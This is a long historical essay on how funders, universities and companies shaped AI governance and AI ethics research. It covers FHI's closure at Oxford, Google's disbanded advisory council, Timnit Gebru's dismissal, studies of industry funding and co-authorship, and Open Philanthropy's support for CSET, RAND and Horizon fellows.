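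Dafoe's training probably explains as much as his employer does. Political scientists who study relations between states are used to asking about arms races, treaties and the balance of power. While still at Yale, he gave a talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, that already divided the subject in three and singled out an international arms race. But he was a research associate of FHI by then, so the talk does not show what he thought before he encountered Bostrom's ideas.

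The influence of Open Philanthropy, Dafoe's funder, is easier to document. Dafoe named two of its staff, Holden Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among the people he owed most for comments and conversations. He also took up the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky had used for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Dafoe lowered the threshold to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" because he wanted to join the wider conversation about AI, though he admitted that a broader term might distract researchers from the largest effects.

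Another explanation is that people elsewhere had already taken up the missing subjects. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) point out that research on AI safety and research on fairness in machine learning had separate origins. The first grew from fears about machines beyond human control, and the second from data mining, discrimination law and cases like the one ProPublica reported. Fairness researchers had held their own workshops since December 2014. Dafoe told readers to prefer neglected questions, so he might reasonably have left out the questions these researchers were studying. But he gave sections to both inequality and the AI race, even though he noted that the research on inequality was extensive and the literature relevant to races was large. His preference for neglected questions therefore cannot fully explain why he gave the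 AI race five pages and discrimination none.

Another Oxford institute offers a limited comparison. In 2019 the university announced a gift from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, for an Institute for Ethics in AI. The Faculty of Philosophy, which also housed FHI, runs the institute and opened it in 2021 with a discussion of AI in a democratic culture. So the faculty did not confine AI research to extreme risks. The two institutes differed in focus because of their founders, their donors and the scholars they chose. The evidence supports the view that Dafoe emphasized extreme stakes because of his institutional home, and states because of his discipline. It does not show that he would have written about discrimination with a different funder.

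Sandberg wrote that with the programme and its agenda the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". Georgetown's editors had done something similar for bioethics. Dafoe was less certain of his document's boundaries. He called it an introduction, not *the* introduction, and invited experts to write about the topics he had neglected, though those most likely to accept were already reading him.

### What Oxford gave and what it cost

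Oxford's name mattered to people working on subjects that were once openly ridiculed. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom described the university as a creaky wheel with hiding places "for fragile weeds to bloom". FHI's staff did not have to teach. They gave evidence to Parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Years later, when they discussed leaving, many hesitated because they valued the connection to Oxford.

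In return, the faculty had a say in who could be an expert. Its members sat on appointment panels, and early candidates needed work that philosophers could understand. Sandberg writes that Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty or who lacked a conventional academic career, and that this sometimes blocked people from under-represented groups. Small tasks took a lot of work. After the donor and the university had both approved one small grant, the institute's staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into the institute's account.

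GovAI left Oxford in 2021. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the announcement to its supporters, says that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior post, that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his appointment. Sandberg says the group left to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. The accounts are compatible, since the announcement also mentioned lower administrative costs as an attraction. GovAI still needed the university's approval for several colleagues to help with the new organisation, so it had a reason to be polite that Sandberg, writing after the institute had closed, did not.

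GovAI remained as dependent on its main donor after leaving Oxford. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy up to July 2022, and less than $1 million from two other funds, one of them run by effective altruists. When supporters asked whether an employee of a Google subsidiary could help lead research on regulating AI companies, a colleague of Dafoe's promised that anyone with a conflict of interest would stand aside from the decisions it affected.

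FHI stayed, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. A large part of the £13.3 million grant, then the biggest in the faculty's history, was still unspent, and much of it was never used. The researcher Jan Kulveit had forecast the Covid epidemic for several governments and found a donor to expand the work, but the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the university's procedures made it too hard to accept. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well.

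Two further problems weakened the institute. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the two-year research posts, resigned in a letter in which he praised Bostrom's ideas but said Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty. In January 2023 a 1996 email became public in which Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised and repudiated it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Later that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 it closed the institute.

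Oxford has said very little about its reasons. Its statement said "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. The chair of the faculty declined an interview.

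The faculty's complaints are known mostly from other people's descriptions. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty paid the bills. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and few FHI staff were philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

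Former staff told Ough they believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. Their account is much fuller than the other side's, but the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy, and Sandberg was writing about his own institute. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how their messages would sound. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, survived when FHI closed, which also counts against the idea that the philosophers simply disliked longtermism.

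Muehlhauser had warned that a young field could suffer if it scorned neighbouring fields. The obvious neighbours for AI risk were computer scientists, and FHI won over many of them but lost the support of the philosophers in its own faculty. The founders of Hastings had refused any link with a university, while the founders of Georgetown's institute had created permanent chairs with the philosophy department. FHI was part of a faculty but relied on temporary contracts and outside money, so the philosophers had little to lose when it closed. Toby Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's original gift also paid for.

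## Company money, university critics and the AI ethics agenda, 2016 to 2021

By 2018 there were institutes for the subjects missing from Dafoe's agenda, and they studied what automated systems were already doing to defendants, job applicants and people on benefits. Many of their researchers came from law, sociology or anthropology. The institutes' money came from American and British foundations, from individuals who had grown rich in technology, and from the companies whose products the researchers criticised.

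### Who housed the critics

Several founders of these institutes worked for technology companies. The social scientist danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft when she opened Data & Society in New York in 2014, and a gift from Microsoft helped start it. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017.

Technology fortunes also paid for university work. In January 2017 a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based mainly at MIT's Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, which spends money made from eBay, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, gave $5 million. The fund was several times what FHI's main donors had given the institute in its first decade, so the critics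 of present-day AI were not short of money by comparison at this point.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice, and invited universities and campaign groups to join. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a study of industry money in AI research, quotes a non-corporate member's complaint that neither the American Civil Liberties Union nor MIT "nor any other nonprofit has any power in this partnership". The human rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020. It had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly.

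In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation, a charity built on a car maker's fortune, put £5 million into a new Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The foundation had also set up the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 1991. Britain had no national bioethics commission, and the Council, though independent of government, had done much of the work of one. The Council also helped to plan the new institute. This shared funder is the most direct link between the two fields, but it does not show that the foundation steered the institute towards bioethical methods. One of the institute's early publications was a survey of British public opinion on facial recognition, which is closer to what Evans wanted from social scientists than to a list of principles.

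### Principles borrowed from medicine

Companies tended to publish ethical principles when they faced criticism. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze images and could have made drone strikes more accurate. Google then said it would not renew the contract and released a set of AI principles (Kowitt 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Facebook promised to develop AI ethically the same year, during the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of its users' data.

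According to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of AI ethics principles by 2019. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found it hard to dismiss the charge that companies wrote principles to delay regulation. A public promise costs a company almost nothing, improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason to wait. But governments and professional societies, which had no regulator to put off, also wrote principles.

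Many of the lists resembled Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues compared several lists in 2018 and found that they fitted the four medical principles, plus a fifth, explicability, for systems whose workings people cannot see. An expert group advising the European Commission then proposed four principles, three of which closely match the medical ones. Mittelstadt argues that the medical model appealed because it was the best-known and most studied approach in applied ethics.

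Evans's explanation of the Belmont principles also fits companies. Like an American official, a company with customers in a hundred countries cannot be seen to impose its own morality, so a short list of principles that nobody rejects suits them both. Mittelstadt similarly says that the search for values acceptable to so many interests makes the results more abstract.

He doubted that the method would work as well outside medicine, for four reasons. The first was that doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and the law obliges doctors to put the patient's interests first, whereas a company's employees owe that kind of duty to its shareholders. A hospital committee weighing two principles is therefore trying to help the patient, while in a company the firm's interests compete with those of the people its product affects.

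Medicine also has a shared professional history, and its codes have grown more detailed over generations, often after scandals, so a doctor can tell what counts as bad conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never meet the people they harm. Dozens of them contribute to one system, and it can be impossible to trace a fault to any one decision.

His third reason is that AI developers had to turn principles into rules on their own, whereas hospitals have committees, policies and past cases to guide them. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may mean incompatible things by the word, and their agreement does not justify any particular reading of it. They discover the difference only when somebody has to write the software.

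Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had little effect on the decisions of engineers and students. A review of research on other professions found that a code made a difference only when an organisation enforced it and built it into its culture.

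Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict laws protect patients from the effects of that need, and that AI had no comparable law. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) agrees and adds that, without a recognised profession, a regulator does not know on whom to impose a standard. The philosopher Elizabeth Seger defended principles in a 2022 commentary. She conceded that they make a poor starting point for design rules but thought they could still change the culture in which developers work.

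The history of bioethics only partly supports Mittelstadt's argument. American doctors had largely neglected the subject when principlism arrived, so medicine did not have all these advantages either, which weakens his appeal to tradition. But the Belmont principles had force because Congress had already required review boards, which supports his point about enforcement. On this evidence, AI in 2019 resembled medicine in about 1970, and most of all it lacked a legislature willing to act.

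Mittelstadt wanted governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to examine businesses as well as individuals, since developers can do only what their employers allow. He declared that he had once been reimbursed for conference travel with DeepMind funding.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help interpret its principles. The council's eight members would consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The members included Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the head of a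 company working on automation in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter against Kay Cole James, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and citing her opposition to a bill against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* also include the employees' argument that the harms of AI follow old patterns of discrimination, so the company should put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions.

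The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had already declined his seat, saying only that he did not believe the council was the right forum. Floridi had not known who the other members would be. According to The Register (2019), he backed the campaign and said Google had "misjudged" what representation meant, but he did not resign. The letter collected nearly 2,500 signatures. On 4 April Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and closed it before it met.

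In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to a "rage mob". She had accepted Google's invitation partly because conservatives suspected the company of suppressing their views, and she saw the invitation as a sign that it wanted to be fair. She compared the employees' hostility to what she had faced in 1961, when she was 12 and one of the black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia.

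Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, regretted the council's closure for practical reasons. Google had drafted a policy on facial recognition and wanted the council to spend a whole day looking for faults in it. She thought everyone, and disadvantaged people most of all, would be less safe without that review. She also pointed out that Google had never called the council an ethics board or meant to give it control over the company. Google had chosen outspoken people who knew things its own staff did not.

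The three sides therefore disagreed about who counts as an expert. Google wanted a range of opinions, the employees wanted members who would bear the harm, and Bryson valued knowledge that the company lacked. Nobody knows whether the council's advice would have changed Google's policy. Google chose the members and could close the council whenever it liked, as biotechnology companies could with their ethics boards. In Google's case, though, the pressure that forced it to act came from its own staff.

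Three weeks later two organisers of a 2018 staff walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment, one of them Whittaker, said that the company was punishing them. Whittaker wrote in a letter that after the council closed, Google told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). A spokesperson said that Google often reassigned people and that "there has been no retaliation here". Whittaker left in July. AI Now belonged to a university and carried on, so leaving Google did not end her work on AI ethics.

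### The paper Google would not approve

Timnit Gebru was known for criticising companies like Google before Google hired her. She and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and almost never wrong about white men. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that two of Google's research leaders, Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, met her at a 2017 workshop for black AI researchers and urged her to join them. She was then at Microsoft's research division, and later co-led a team on AI ethics at Google.

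In 2020 Gebru, several colleagues and researchers at the University of Washington wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. It covered the racial bias such models absorb and the energy needed to train them. Google was already using such a model in its search engine. Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper, which she had submitted to a conference (Fortune, 2020).

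Dean and Gebru disagree about nearly everything after that. Dean, by then head of Google's AI work, told staff that internal reviewers had judged the paper below the company's standard because it left out important work by others, such as research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru had offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made later reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a handover. She said she had asked to agree on a last date when she returned from holiday, but that Google cut off her email and fired her before then. More than 1,400 Google employees soon signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review.

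Dean's objection could have been sincere, since any reviewer might complain of missing references. But the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal documents, published by Reuters in December 2020, that told Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain subjects. These instructions are much better evidence of influence than a list of grants because they show what the company wanted, though not how many papers changed as a result.

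In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell (Kahn 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). The company said she had moved confidential files out of its systems. She had been searching her emails for evidence about how Gebru had been treated.

A year to the day after her departure, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). The Rockefeller Foundation had also been among the first donors to Hastings. Gebru was wary of foundations. She wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy and the government's plans for AI research, and DAIR intended to earn part of its income from consulting.

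Her career allows a rough comparison of her work before and after a move. She studied bias in commercial systems both before and during her time at Google, which suggests that the company hired a critic and did not convert her. At DAIR she asked broader questions. An early project used aerial photographs to trace how apartheid still shapes land use in South Africa, and found that most vacant land in one crowded, poor area had become wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. Time described her focus as moving from whether a system is biased to who builds AI and who benefits from it. Google might never have approved that research, or she might have come to it anyway after being pushed out.

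### How many professors took company money

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how much university researchers depended on technology companies. They listed the tenured and tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their CVs and websites for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI published between January 2015 and April 2020 counted as an ethics researcher.

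| Group | People | Funding known | Directly funded by the companies | Share of those known | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI researchers | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics researchers | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows the range of possible results, from none of the people with unknown funding having taken company money to all of them having done so. If past jobs, internships and company support during a doctorate are also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some tie to the companies.

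The 58% figure became well known, but the row above it matters as much, because it shows that ethics researchers were no more likely to have company money than other AI researchers. Companies may simply have funded good computer scientists, some of whom also wrote about fairness. The study also leaves out the lawyers and sociologists at places like AI Now, and it counts a single award at any point in a career the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties to companies but did not compare what funded and unfunded people wrote, so their study does not show whether the money affected the work.

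They argued that the funding had these effects by comparing the technology companies to the tobacco industry. In 1954, as reports linked smoking to cancer, American tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with public health experts. They then set up a research council, which had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers by 1986. Most of the money went to work unrelated to smoking and health. Lawyers often chose the projects, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and looked for scientists who would blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

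Abdalla and Abdalla saw a similar pattern after 2016, when public opinion of technology companies began to worsen and the companies began to fund ethics work. At least one technology company sponsored the main conference on fairness and accountability in every year they examined. They also cite reporting of a possible selection effect, in which an adviser told Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

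Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged the limits of their comparison between technology and tobacco companies. The public knows what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release their files, and nobody had obtained such files from the technology companies. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and it is easier to link a death to cigarettes than a weaker democracy to a recommendation algorithm. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in academics who assumed that peer review would protect them. That reaction may have won them readers, but it isn't evidence that the cases are alike. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

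Google has said that policy influence does not drive its work with universities, and a former employee in its policy department has disputed this from personal experience. But in 2017 the company questioned a watchdog's report on Google's academic funding because the watchdog took money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla raise the same concern about Google's own funding of academics.

Interviews come closer to showing how company money affects research. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks, 30 each in the United States, Britain and Australia, between May 2022 and March 2023. Some had changed their research plans to suit companies, or described the same plans in terms companies would like. Others worried mainly that industry would lose interest in them. One humanities scholar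 said big companies wanted AI ethicists while public funders were cutting the humanities, so colleagues were "rebranding themselves" to get the money.

Much of the pressure came from universities and national funders, which reward applied work with outside partners. Academics on insecure contracts also expected to move between universities and companies. A government investigating who made AI research depend on industry would therefore have to examine its own grant rules. Researchers reported influence effects in the interviews, but the interviews don't establish how common those effects were. Interviewees recommended other interviewees, and all belonged to networks that had chosen to call their subject AI.

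Foundations independent of the industry may still follow its lead. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2023, scholars and campaigners had to present their work as being about AI, whether for or against it, to win grants, while donors rushed to respond to the "AI moment". It also argues that critics who debate whether a model is safe or biased help the industry by keeping attention on the model and away from its owners. The shift in grants is plausible and could be checked against foundations' records. The claim about critics is harder to test, because almost any criticism of a product could count as helping the industry.

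### Two sets of co-authors

By the end of this period, researchers worried about future catastrophe and those worried about present injustice were openly at odds. Many in AI ethics objected that speculative dangers drew money and attention away from people AI was already harming. Safety researchers often complained that calls for justice gave engineers nothing they could build. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes both objections and measures how rarely the two groups worked together.

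Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check with a language model. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

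The main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both group figures because a link between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' scores. These percentages imply that of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 crossed between the groups. If the same researchers had chosen the same number of partners without regard to subject, about half the links would have been within a group.

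The calculation seems to allow only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller either assigned each mixed author to a side or left them out. If they left them out, the 83% figure covers only the half of the field least likely to cross over.

The other evidence for a deep divide is weaker than the headline finding. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few authors is a feature of the network as a whole. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled version, so the two groups were less connected than chance would predict but not cut off from each other.

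These findings do not show why the groups are separate. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding streams and departments, but they did not record who employed or paid anybody. People usually write papers with supervisors and colleagues who share their subject, so two specialties with no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech, might be just as separate by this measure, but the study did not include such a pair for comparison. The data also begin in 2020, after each side had its own institutes and donors, so they cannot show whether these caused the split or people who already disagreed chose different ones. A study that followed authors as they changed employers could begin to distinguish the two explanations.

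*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the subjects of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and past harms, and the safety papers more with risks from what AI might become able to do. But the ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences, while most of the safety papers came from a list of organisations that included OpenAI, FHI and GovAI. A safety paper presented at an ethics conference would count as ethics, so the comparison partly reflects where papers were presented and which organisations produced them. Both groups still wrote about opaque systems, results that nobody could reproduce, and the lack of adequate rules.

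## Think tanks, fellowships and who counts as an AI policy expert, 2019 to 2025

The officials and congressional aides who write rules for AI have little time to read conference papers. They rely on think tanks, which send them short reports and sometimes lend them staff. From 2019 Open Philanthropy, already the main donor to AI governance research at Oxford, paid for such reports and staff in Washington. Researchers on AI ethics had a much looser network there. By 2023 some of them were complaining that Congress heard too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm AI was already doing.

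### A security think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about three times its largest grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSET was part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and wrote mainly for people who worked on national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He recruited a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon official who had planned cyber operations, and a former chief judge of the military's appeals court. Helen Toner, his director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Allan Dafoe's centre at Oxford.

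*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the center. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials often confused being ahead in technology with being safe. A country in the lead can still cause an accident or frighten a rival into striking first. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to hear from advisers who took those dangers seriously and whom they already respected. It was more open than most funders about selecting people who shared its outlook, describing Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and saying it believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

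Open Philanthropy also said it worried that regulating AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might prompt regulation by drawing attention to the subject. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million, which brought the total to about $102 million. By then, CSET said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former staff worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Dewey Murdick, the new director, said the grant let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables. Few think tanks have that freedom, but the donor had already chosen the subject,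 the first director and the audience, so it had little need to choose the reports.

### Gifts to RAND

In 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, one of the country's oldest think tanks, and Open Philanthropy began to fund AI work there too. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It gave $10 million for biosecurity research in May and $10.5 million in October, part of which paid for a new centre on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Three later gifts totalled $13.5 million, including $6 million for RAND's work on technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists a further $10 million, from September 2025, for testing AI systems for dangerous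 capabilities. These gifts total $49.5 million, and Matheny could spend all but the last at his own discretion.

Open Philanthropy was funding a person more than a project, as DARPA did in its early computing programmes. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes. He may well be right, because a donor who trusts the chief executive's priorities has no reason to interfere with an analyst's findings. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND employees still worried that it had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy.

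RAND is a better test case than CSET because it existed long before it received the money. The training programme and the new centres suggest that new people brought the new subjects, which would be selection rather than influence. But the new chief executive and the new donor arrived within a year of each other, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with a careful count of reports.

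### Horizon's fellows

While hiring for CSET in 2019, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot met engineers who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Employers found it safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. In 2022 he started a fellowship to teach engineers about policy instead, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy incubated it and provided nearly $3 million for the first group.

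Zwetsloot described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how government works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks until they and a host choose each other, and Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below what technology companies offer because he wanted people who would stay in government afterwards.

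Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed Horizon's fellowship programme had stayed in policy or public service. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* records that by the end of 2025 Horizon counted more than 150 people whom its programmes had helped into technology policy.

Tax filings only partly show who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles those filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that pass on money for unnamed donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be much higher.

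### What Politico found, and the replies

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made these arrangements widely known. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to lead on AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked mainly on biotechnology. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

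The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied how young fields grow, recommended grants to CSET and RAND while sitting on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

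Zwetsloot answered that Horizon does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. He also told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy.

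An August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship complicates the denial about screening. It invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The language about catastrophic risks later disappeared from Horizon's site. Such an invitation can affect who applies even if the judges never ask about applicants' beliefs. The best check would be the list of rejected applicants, which is private.

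The fellows did not all hold the same views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted the ideas of effective altruism and had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

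### Which policies came from the network

Licensing has the clearest paper trail. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a donor to the AI ethics fund at MIT and Harvard. The plan would require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the draft was not final. Matheny later recommended licensing to a House committee, and so did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley then included licensing in their proposed framework. Blumenthal's office would not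 say whether its Horizon fellow had worked on it.

Licensing had other supporters, notably Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company might have gained from rules that kept rivals out. Critics thought that keeping rivals out was the real purpose. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Whether this is true depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much a growing company must pay when it crosses it. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, did not back licensing, and its co-founder Jack Clark said that it "looks like picking winners". Licensing is the policy with the best-documented links to the network, but Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2025.

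The network had more success with export controls, which limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and so limit the computing power available there to train large models. Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, went to the White House under Matheny and helped to design the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from records obtained under freedom of information law, that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz accused such staff of shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

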